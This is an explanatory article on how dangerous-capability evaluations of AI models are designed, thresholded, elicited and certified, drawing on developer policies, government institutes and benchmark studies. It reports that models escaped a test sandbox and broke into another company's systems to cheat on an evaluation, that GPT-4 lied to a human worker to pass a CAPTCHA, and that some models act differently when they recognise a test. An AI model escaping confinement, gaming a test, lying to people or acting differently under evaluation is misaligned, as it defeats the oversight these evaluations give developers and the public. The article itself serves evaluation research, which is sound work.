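# Certifying dangerous-capability evaluations of AI systems, and the pressure on evaluators to reach conclusions

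## What these evaluations decide and what certifying means

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI system can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks on its own. Developers run many of them when a new model is nearly ready, because someone has to state whether the model is capable enough that the developer must change how it is trained, how closely it is guarded against theft, or who it is released to. An error either puts a dangerous tool into circulation or holds back an expensive product. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety, points out that these assessments determine whether systems costing billions of dollars can go into use at all (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

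### Capability, propensity and risk

A capability is what a model can do when someone gets its best work out of it, and a propensity is what it tends to do. A model can easily have a dangerous capability without a bad propensity, or the reverse, as Carter Musheno explains in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A model that obediently helps a criminal has a dangerous capability, though perhaps no bad tendencies. A model may also break rules in an effort to be helpful, which is a bad tendency, but be too weak to hurt anyone.

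Dangerous-capability evaluations test for the first property. A model that refuses every request for a nerve-agent recipe still has the capability if it would supply a working recipe once its refusals were removed. Developers therefore frequently give government testers a version with reduced safeguards or none, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

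In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The incident showed both capability, because the break-in took skill, and propensity, because the models attempted it without being instructed to.

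Risk differs from capability because it also depends on who has the model and what obstacles that person still faces. Musheno pictures a harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's resources as a ladder. Everyone starts with some rungs (money, training, equipment, materials), AI can add others, and the risk depends on the gap that remains. A very good explanation of uranium enrichment barely helps a hobbyist, who still has no centrifuges, but it might close a real gap for a state with a civilian nuclear programme. Evaluators therefore can't turn a capability result into a risk estimate without a detailed account of how the harm would come about, which they call a risk model or threat model.

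### Thresholds, elicitation, uplift and proxy tasks

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Some developers place a "high" level of cyber risk at the point where a model can automate an attack from end to end, or can find and exploit vulnerabilities of practical use to an attacker. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's AI Security Institute wrote in its first year, adds that evaluators should define in advance which test results would count as above the threshold. This is hard to do, but without it, the people reading the results can change what counts after seeing them.

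Models do not show their full ability when simply asked. Elicitation means drawing it out through better prompts, software tools, extra training and more computing power. When the research group METR tested whether models could copy themselves across the internet, it looked for the prompts that produced the best performance and gave the models helpful tools. It also trained them further on component skills, such as finding the relevant file among many, as TIME magazine reported. Evaluators do this because criminals might put the same effort into drawing out a model's abilities.

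Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the resources they already had, so the result depends heavily on the comparison group. In one study that Musheno cites, non-experts using a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. That study tested written protocols, not laboratory work. A trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multistage procedure. The two results are compatible, and anyone stating a verdict has to say whether the threshold is about writing a protocol or completing a procedure.

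The gap between writing and doing arises partly because nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment. Evaluators instead use a proxy task, a safe or simplified stand-in for the dangerous one. The most common proxy in cybersecurity is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text on a computer set up for the purpose. Finding it requires some of the skills of a real intrusion, and a program can score the attempt. The AI Security Institute wants evaluators to work with specialists in each field to gather evidence on how well success on the proxy predicts success at the real task.

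### The three verdicts

At the end of testing, somebody has to choose between three conclusions: the model has reached the threshold, the evidence rules this out, or the evidence does not rule it out. The third means only that the evidence fails to show the model is below the threshold, not that the model can help to build a weapon or that the testers found nothing. A developer may then treat the model as though it had reached the threshold, which is a precautionary classification. This situation is now common. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" level of biological misuse risk, and that developers of leading closed models have designated those models as high-risk for cyber and biological misuse and added safeguards accordingly.

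Showing that a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold takes a very different kind of evidence from ruling it out. A single sound success is enough to show that a model can do a harmful task, as long as the testers used the model in a way open to the people one is worried about. If the threshold demands reliable performance, it takes more than one success, but the logic is the same. Ruling the capability out means showing that the model would fail at the task however those people used it, with every prompt, tool and round of additional training available to them. Testers can try only a small selection of these, so the worst behaviour they find is, as Bengio and colleagues put it, only a lower bound on the worst that is possible.

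A success is good evidence of the tested ability only if the test is sound. A model may succeed because its testers practised on the same tasks that they later used for the test, or because it got hold of the answers. OpenAI would have learned nothing about its models' ability to solve the problems by accepting a score they obtained with stolen solutions, though the theft was good evidence of another ability. A careful tester can look for these errors in the record of a particular attempt.

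Failures are harder to interpret, because they count as evidence of absence only when one adds assumptions:

- The testers pushed the model about as hard as a determined attacker would. The AI Security Institute conceded in its first year that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach that ceiling.
- The tasks covered the skills that matter. The institute found that a model's performance could vary greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so that a low score in one is poor evidence about the rest.
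- The model did its best. Some frontier systems can now recognise when they are in a test and behave differently as a result.
- Nobody will find a better way of using the model after its release.

How many failures are enough is a statistical matter, and the number grows as the success rate that one wants to exclude gets smaller.

Evaluators can still sometimes rule out a dangerous capability. In its early work, METR reasoned that if a model given every advantage came nowhere near copying itself, it was relatively safe to conclude that neither that model nor a slightly stronger version could do so in the real world. The gap was large enough to allow for the testers' own mistakes. Confidence should therefore fall as models approach the threshold, even if the tests get no worse. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told TIME that she expected this.

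### Certification

In the broad sense, certification is a formal statement by a named person or body that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold. A developer that publishes such a statement with a new model is certifying in this sense, even without a licence to do so. In the narrower, more familiar sense, an authority issues a certificate under law, usually for safety as a whole. The AI Security Institute judged that the science was too immature for this, and that independent tests could give a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses but no confident assurance that it was safe. Saying that a model is below one threshold is a more modest claim than saying that it is safe, but it still depends on all the assumptions needed for a verdict of "ruled out".

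Neither US federal law nor California law provides for a formal certificate of this kind, though California legislators considered one. According to the law firm Pillsbury, their bill, SB 813, originally would have let private organisations certify AI models and would have given the developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. A later draft, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, still provided for certifying models, but the version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 did not. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state designates "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state does not endorse any model, and developers do not have to hire one of these organisations. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant but not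 conclusive.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, argues that it works as a licensing regime in practice, since the administration withdrew public access to one Anthropic model and then had OpenAI limit the release of another. That may well be right about the government's power, but permission to release a model does not amount to certification. The government also published no criteria for granting permission, as De Mooy (2026) complained in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, so an outsider who learns that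 a model was allowed cannot tell which capability it was supposed to lack, or at what level.

Congress may change this. The MONITOR Act, still a Senate proposal in early December 2026, would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The European Union's AI Act already lets the EU's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers, but policing developers is different from attesting that a model lacks a capability.

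### The evaluators and their short history

Four kinds of evaluator do this work. The developer's own staff test the model, usually before anyone else has seen it. Outside organisations such as METR test it by agreement with the developer, with only the access the developer grants. Government institutes can draw on secret information about threats, although Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that nobody in the United States is legally required to act on the American institute's findings. Auditors check a developer's internal controls and procedures, typically against a law or standard, and may run no capability tests themselves.

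The field is only a few years old. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit, because she thought a neutral third party should develop such tests. OpenAI asked the center to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and the team examined whether the model could gather resources, copy itself and stay hidden on a server. Under supervision, GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors, by hiring a human worker online and claiming to have impaired vision. The team still concluded that the versions it tested did not appear able to replicate on their own. This was an early rule-out claim, and its wording was suitably cautious. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute, and in December ARC Evals became the independent nonprofit METR. The British institute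 was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026.

Not long after the spin-out, METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME that "the evals are not ready". The Singapore Consensus of 2026 contains a similar judgement. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute, some of whose colleagues issue the verdicts. Bengio and colleagues write that, in general, current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability ...". METR's argument from distance still looks sound for a weak model far below every threshold. The statement matters most for models close to a threshold, where a developer most needs an answer.

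## Setting the threshold and choosing the tests

Before running any tests, evaluators make choices that determine much of what they can conclude. They decide whom they are worried about, where those people would get stuck, and what ability in a model would get them past that point. Then they choose tasks as proxies for that ability, and they should write down which score will lead to which verdict.

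### From a threat to an ability

The work begins with a threat model, which names an actor, the actor's resources and the steps that lead to the harm. Developers usually write it with specialists, who reason from past attacks and the capabilities they expect future models to have, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), in which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' practice.

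The choice of actor affects the rest of the evaluation. Two biology graduates in a rented laboratory may give up when their cell cultures keep dying and they can't tell why. A state weapons programme employs people who can diagnose that problem, and would gain more from a model that could help design a new weapon. A test of whether a model can troubleshoot cell cultures would therefore be a poor measure of how much it could help the state programme.

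Evaluators then go through the steps and identify where the actor would fail. A step is a bottleneck if the actor can't get past it with the money, skills and information they already have. Evaluators test for whatever ability would remove the bottleneck. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds in roughly this way. It works out the main paths to severe harm, then looks for "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause harm by one of them (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

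Meta's policy, in the same collection, gives a good example of a testable ability. It describes small groups with low or moderate skill that "can consistently execute relevant and complex wet-lab biological protocols", where wet-lab work means hands-on work with chemicals and living material. Testers can give people protocols and count how many they complete, though someone still has to decide what success rate counts as "consistently".

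### How the companies word their thresholds

Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. How a developer words that condition therefore strongly affects when stricter safeguards are due.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention once connected to equipment. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as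 well. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic distinguishes CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2, for novel ones. CB-1 derives from a threshold that the company called CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) in 2025. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy such weapons.

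More recently, version 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed the wording of CB-2. The policy reached version 3.4 in July. CB-2 previously concerned the help a model could give to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The revised threshold requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls this a clarification. If the summary is accurate, it looks more like a higher threshold, because a model could greatly help a team of experts without being able to replace the best specialists.

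Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its framework, a model reaches the first level for these weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. METR used this version when it compared companies' policies in December 2025.

All of these definitions mix things that testers could measure with things that somebody has to judge:

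| Threshold | Testers could measure | Somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Whether participants are novices, and which tools the comparison group had | How much assistance is "meaningful", and for how many novices |
| OpenAI, Critical | Whether a human intervened | Which threats are "highly dangerous" and which are novel |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (2025 wording) | Participants' education, and the tasks they complete | How much help is "significant" |
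| Anthropic, CB-2 | How the model compares with specialists on chosen tasks | Who is world-leading, and whether the tasks cover the whole development |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | How much more often people succeed in a chosen scenario | How many would try, and how much harm they would do |

Judgements about what a threshold means can easily decide the verdict. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that the High threshold leaves open whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Suppose that 30 out of 100 novices complete a suitable task with the model's help, and none do without it. The model has reached the threshold if it means some novices, but is far below it if it means nearly all. If the threshold means one in 10,000, even a trial in which all 100 novices failed would provide almost no evidence that the model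 was below it.

Google DeepMind's wording may be the hardest to apply, although it sounds the most mathematical. Expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. A trial with volunteers helps estimate only the likelihood of success. Estimates of the other two have to come from historians, intelligence agencies or guesswork.

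In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". The AI Lab Watch post objects that models might make human attackers far more effective well before they automate anything. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the Critical threshold in plain language as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to discover new weaknesses in many well-protected systems and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. Testers can tell from a log whether a person guided the model, but not whether the systems were well protected.

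Some developers deliberately leave numbers out of their thresholds. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while the science is young. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models instead requires companies that sign it to define "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. xAI and Magic, two developers whose policies METR also examined, rely much more on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a qualitative description, but the benchmark measures performance on a proxy task, and the company still has to show that the danger begins at the chosen score.

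### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum divides the tests into relative capability assessments, bottleneck assessments and threat simulation assessments. They differ greatly in cost and in how much the evaluator has to assume before a good result is reassuring.

A relative capability assessment compares the new model with one already evaluated. It mostly uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that a program can mark, so it is quick and cheap. The developer can argue that the new model is weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, or that it is about as strong as one that is safe because of particular safeguards and will have the same ones. Any mistake in the old verdict carries over to the new one. The comparison also fails if the new model is no better in general but has improved in the narrow area that matters, which is why the Forum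 wants specialists to look for such exceptions.

The choice of comparison is just as important. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that a model called Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", which consists of models anyone can download. The evidence included a trial with people, not only benchmark scores. The argument has some force, because an attacker who can already download an equally capable model gains little from another. But the comparison doesn't measure how dangerous the downloadable models are. If every developer compares its model with the best open one, the acceptable level of risk rises whenever somebody releases a stronger open model. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 avoids this drift. A developer could truthfully report that a model adds no risk relative to open models but crosses a threshold relative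 to the 2021 baseline.

Bottleneck assessments test the hard steps directly. If specialists think a lack of laboratory skill stops novices, the evaluators test whether the model can get novices through laboratory protocols. Experts must identify the step, write the tasks, set their difficulty and often mark the answers, so this takes longer than running a benchmark. A clear failure supports the strong claim that the obstacle would remain even if everyone had the model, but only if the specialists have found a real bottleneck. If an attacker could pay a contractor to do the difficult step, the model's inability to teach it would be no protection. A success doesn't show that an attack would work, since other obstacles may remain. The Forum suggests precautionary safeguards or further assessment after a success.

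In a threat simulation, people or models attempt a large part of the harmful activity, with safe substitutes for the dangerous parts. For example, novices might work through simulated versions of the central steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, so that evaluators can compare their success. This method doesn't require evaluators to assume that one particular skill is the bottleneck. They can also use it to quantify the increase in risk and check whether proposed safeguards would reduce it.

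This is the most demanding of the three assessments because evaluators have to recruit enough suitable people, keep them working long enough, and make the exercise realistic without making it dangerous. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, identified recruitment, realism and statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists) as central difficulties, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

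A developer can save money by running the cheaper tests first. A relative assessment is usually enough for a model well behind the leading ones. If it isn't, the developer moves on to a bottleneck assessment, and then to a threat simulation if no obstacle seems to remain. Developers often run these tests side by side, however. The Forum also recommends occasional trials with people even when the earlier tests don't call for them, because such trials can show that a supposed bottleneck was not a real obstacle.

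### The safety buffer and the decision rule

Testers rarely draw out everything a model can do, and the model may improve through better tools or further training before anyone tests it again. A careful developer therefore acts at a score below the level it actually fears. The distance between the two is the safety buffer. In its simplest form:

*trigger score = danger level − ability the testers probably missed − improvement expected before the next test*

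All three quantities on the right are estimates, and fast progress makes the last one large unless the developer tests more often. The buffer should also be wider for a model that people can download, because the company can't withdraw those copies as it could a model running on its own servers. The Forum lists the reversibility of a release and planned increases in model size among the factors that affect when developers need to test.

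With a wide buffer, the developer restricts some models that could not have done the harm, and honest biologists have some of their requests refused. A narrow buffer avoids these problems but makes it more likely that a model will cross the threshold unnoticed. METR found that companies' policies commit them to assessing whether models are approaching a threshold. That commitment implies some buffer, but it is much less definite than a trigger score.

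The trigger also has to be set before the results are known. Suppose a model scores 52% on a test with no trigger. People who want to release the model can argue reasonably for a trigger of 55%, and people who are worried about it can argue just as reasonably for 50%. This is the practical reason for the AI Security Institute's advice to decide in advance what results will mean. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* paper identifies the lack of well-defined criteria as a shared limitation of earlier uplift studies. Its definition of material uplift helps by specifying a comparison with other publicly available research and tools, but somebody must still decide how large an increase is material.

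A complete rule also covers awkward outcomes, such as a trial too small to settle anything. Otherwise, readers tend to interpret an inconclusive result as the one they hoped for. If evaluators find a fault in a test after running it, such as wrong answers in the marking key, they can correct it openly and report the result with and without the correction, which is very different from changing the threshold.

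### A biological example

This example uses invented figures to show how the steps might fit together. Three people with biology degrees, a modest budget and an ordinary laboratory want to produce a known pathogen without state help. They can already search the internet and read the scientific literature.

Specialists review the project and conclude that the group could plan it but would fail at the laboratory work. Written methods leave out much of what experienced workers know, and the group could not find the cause when a procedure went wrong. The ability of concern is therefore diagnosing failed laboratory work well enough for novices to finish procedures they would otherwise abandon.

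The evaluators write 200 unpublished questions, each describing a failed experiment with a harmless organism, and give them to people first. Practising specialists average 40%, and novices with the internet average 15%. The evaluators put the danger level at 40%, on the reasoning that a model as good as a practising specialist would supply the adviser whom the group lacks. They allow six points for ability that their testing may miss and six for progress before the next test, which puts the trigger at 28%. Before testing the model, they write down the rule:

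- Below 28%, they rule the capability out until the next scheduled test.
- From 28% to 40%, they hold a trial in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure with or without the model. The developer does not release the model until the trial is over.
- Above 40%, the developer adds safeguards at once as a precaution, and the trial decides whether it may later remove them.
- In the trial, an increase of 15 percentage points in the completion rate counts as reaching the threshold. If the results exclude an increase that large, the evaluators rule the capability out. If they do neither, the verdict is "not ruled out" and the safeguards apply.

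Someone could object to almost every number here. For example, a model that performs half as well as the specialists might still be dangerous, because it can keep answering questions indefinitely. Writing the rule down lets critics raise such objections before anyone knows whether accepting them would delay a product.

### How a proxy can mislead

The same example can go wrong in several ways, and a safety buffer protects against only some of them.

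The questions might be too easy. If novices with a search engine also scored 40%, a model could reach that score without removing any obstacle for them, and the developer would restrict it unnecessarily. Multiple-choice tests are especially prone to this, because guessing earns marks. WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of a widely used set of questions on hazardous knowledge, has 408 questions with four options each, so a model that knew no chemistry would get about 102 right by guessing.

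Questions that are too hard produce the more dangerous error. If the specialists scored only 5%, a model that scored 4% would look too incompetent to be dangerous, even though it was nearly as useful as they are. A test may also require the model to do the whole job alone, when a real group would need help with only one part of it. Giving the test to people first is a fairly inexpensive way to guard against both mistakes.

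A test is saturated when the leading models all score near the maximum. It can no longer show whether the newest model is slightly or vastly better than the last. Developers usually respond by writing harder questions, but then they also need a new trigger percentage, because keeping the old one would raise the level of capability needed to reach the threshold.

The hardest fault to correct is a proxy that differs from the real task, because a model can then do well or badly for reasons unrelated to the threat. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, criticises existing ones for "testing factual recall rather than actionable scenarios". *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that WMDP-Chem doesn't assess whether a model would give hazardous help in an interactive setting. Test questions also supply the relevant facts, whereas a novice whose experiment has failed may not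 know which facts to give the model.

*LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), a large study, compared language models' own performance with that of novices using them. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of four benchmarks. The models often scored higher still on their own, so a model's score may overstate what a novice gets from it, at least until novices learn to use it better. The model seemed to help less on one virology test. Scale AI, a company that makes AI tests and training data, suggests this was because the participants had been given a key reference paper. The study took place entirely on computers, so participants never had to turn their answers into laboratory work. The laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect, which is a reason not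 to assume that they could have.

### What DualChem can establish

DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI announced on 28 October 2026, and the first benchmark from its partnership with the American government's evaluation institute. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. The questions cover topics such as molecular design, synthesis and purification, and are deliberately ambiguous, in that the same answer could serve honest research or a harmful project. Scale tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50%, and the best scored about 67%. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that access to a language model raised the scores of people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry from about 32% to about 48%.

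These results suggest that current models can answer many practical chemistry questions and can help people with some training answer more of them. The best score leaves room for improvement, so the test can still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Scale kept the questions out of circulation because, as its head of policy told FedScoop, models can learn the content of widely distributed tests. DualChem is therefore well suited to relative assessments.

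Reaching a verdict about chemical weapons from these scores would be much harder. A correct answer about purification shows knowledge that an attacker might need, but any working chemist needs it too. Nobody in the study had to make anything. The participants had chemistry degrees, so they might count as novices under OpenAI's definition, but their results don't show what happens when the user has no training. The size of the uplift is also hard to interpret, since the announcement doesn't specify what the unassisted participants could consult. A 16-point improvement would be much less worrying if they had relied on memory alone than if they could search the internet.

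DualChem also provides evidence about how models behave and how well their safeguards work. Models frequently recognised that a question was potentially dual-use but answered it anyway, and their ratings of how serious a question was agreed only weakly with those of experts. An evaluator measuring capability has to keep this evidence separate, because marking a refusal as a wrong answer would understate what a cautious model knows.

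Scale did not attach a danger level to any score in its announcement, and its head of policy said that the government is responsible for the analysis and the policy decisions. To set a trigger, the government would first need to know how DualChem scores relate to success at the difficult steps of a real project. It could give the test to chemists who can complete safe versions of those steps and to chemists who cannot, and see what score separates the two groups. Until someone does that, a rise from 67% to 80% would show that models had improved at these questions, but not whether they had crossed a threshold.

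## Getting the model to show what it can do

A well-chosen test with a sensible trigger score can still lead to the wrong verdict if the testers do too little to draw out the model's ability, a process called elicitation. A model may score zero on a hacking exercise because it doesn't know how to break in, because it refused to try, or because it ran out of computing budget halfway through. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is "just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites 2024 work by METR in which, on some tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

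### What each choice does to the score

Testers usually want a version of the model that does not refuse, because a test of the released version may measure its refusals more than its knowledge. In 2025, before OpenAI released gpt-oss for anyone to download, the model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, then trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and it beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. Because refusals can hide knowledge, *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for these evaluations, measures the two separately. Counting refusals alone would also understate the risk from a model that refuses most requests but gives useful help on the few it answers.

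Tools matter because a language model on its own only produces text. Testers connect it to a command line, a web browser or other programs through a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's instructions to the tools and returns the results. Without one, a hacking test can only measure how well the model describes hacking. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also builds scaffolds in which several copies of a model criticise each other's work. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research has found that elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as increasing the computing power used for training five- to twentyfold. A good scaffold also manages the model's memory. A model can take in only so much text at once, so on long tasks AISI has the model replace the record of its earlier steps with a summary. Without this, the attempt has to stop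 when the memory fills up, and the model appears less capable than it is.

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow subject. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a model as an attacker might if they had machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. In biology the model improved substantially, mostly because it stopped refusing and could search the web, but it still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, where the model had never refused, fine-tuning barely changed the scores. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on promising approaches. Leaving out fine-tuning would therefore have made little difference to the cybersecurity result, but nobody could have known that without trying it. Skipping it is hardest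 to defend when people can download the model and train it themselves.

Specialists can find abilities that automated tests miss. In expert red teaming, someone who knows the field works with the model and can follow up an answer that is half right. AISI has these experts either work through the defined steps of a scenario or pursue a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, to see how far the model gets. Without them, a model may do poorly only because the questions were clumsy. But an expert can also make a model look more dangerous than it is by supplying judgement that a novice attacker would lack. When the threat comes from inexperienced people, AISI wants prompts like those they would write, for example ones taken from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. Red teaming also has limited coverage, since the specialists usually try each scenario only once.

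The number of attempts matters because models are inconsistent and an attacker can often try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each exercise to solve three-quarters of a professional-level hacking set. They thought this might be practical for well-resourced attackers searching published code for weaknesses, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. A test that allows only one attempt therefore understates the danger from attackers searching published code much more than the danger from those trying to stay unnoticed.

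Scores also depend on whether the model is told when an answer is wrong. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, this added about 25 percentage points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, and about nine when they didn't. A hacker usually learns quickly whether an attack worked, so a test without feedback will tend to understate how much a model could help a hacker. Somebody growing a pathogen may wait weeks to discover that a step failed, so the result without feedback is probably the better guide to that threat.

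### How much the budget changes the result

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Testers cap the number of tokens a model may use on each attempt, and a low cap can lead them to underestimate what the model can do. AISI measured this effect in its hacking exercises by estimating each model's 80% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes four times out of five, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which covers models released up to April 2026, the horizon of frontier models was roughly two hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million.

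An attacker could easily afford the larger budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, an attempt with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks remained unsolved until the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million. Testing at this budget is much more expensive for an evaluator than for an attacker with one target, because the evaluator has to run many tasks several times each. Each doubling of the budget also raises the success rate by only about the same number of percentage points as the last.

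This is a fairly recent problem. AISI and Irregular found that earlier models tended to lose track of long tasks, so extra budget mostly added cost. Models released since November 2025 can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Small budgets therefore also understate progress from one model to the next. AISI's estimate of the recent trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer who sets a safety buffer from low-budget tests is therefore likely to underestimate both how much ability the testers missed and how much models will improve before the next test.

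Outside cybersecurity, the gains vary greatly. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token cap from one million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, though the gain differed a lot between models. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, a much larger increase made almost no difference. They report gains of about one point or less on two programming benchmarks, while AISI's own summary gives about 25% for the same two, mainly because the starting budgets differ. The summary starts from one million tokens, whereas the study starts from the largest budgets that other evaluators typically use, about 7 million on one benchmark and 16 million on the other.

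### Deciding when the testers have done enough

Testers need a standard for how much elicitation is enough. One option is to match the effort expected of the attacker in the threat model. The European Union's Code of Practice asks companies to use elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers and minimises deception by the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). This standard only works if the evaluator says who the attacker is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% on this point because it had tied its elicitation effort to the resources of the people in its threat models, but had not given enough detail on what it assumed those resources were. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is better in this respect because it gives a figure, a million dollars, that readers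 can dispute if they think it is too low.

An evaluator who assumes that attackers have little money still needs a strong test. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports that less than $36 of computing could improve a model's performance on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40%. Repeatedly refining the prompt worked better than rerunning the same attempt.

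Testers can also check whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out. If it is, they have found only a lower bound on the model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

*slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2*

The slope is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in the token budget would add if the recent trend continued. In the study, a slope below one point counts as nearly flat. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 61.5% with 50 million. The slope is about five points, so the testers have not reached the model's limit, even though the gain looks small. All ten models that took AISI's hacking exercises in the study were still improving at the maximum of 50 million tokens.

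A flat curve is weaker evidence, because a time limit or a poor scaffold can also stop a model from improving. The curve may also look flat because the budget is far too small. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 milestones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have seen no completed attacks and might have concluded that models couldn't carry one out. Partial scores help because they show whether a model is getting closer to finishing.

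Irregular suggests choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 20 attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $100. The cost per success tends to fall as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rise once the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that would fail anyway. The lowest point is a good estimate of what an economical attacker would spend. But it is not the limit of the model's ability, and a state might pay far more for a single success against an important target.

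Comparing results from independent teams is another check. AISI and Irregular used separate sets of private tasks, and both found that newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. A flaw in one set of tasks could not easily explain both results. But the two teams managed the models' memory in similar ways, so both may have missed abilities that a different scaffold would have brought out.

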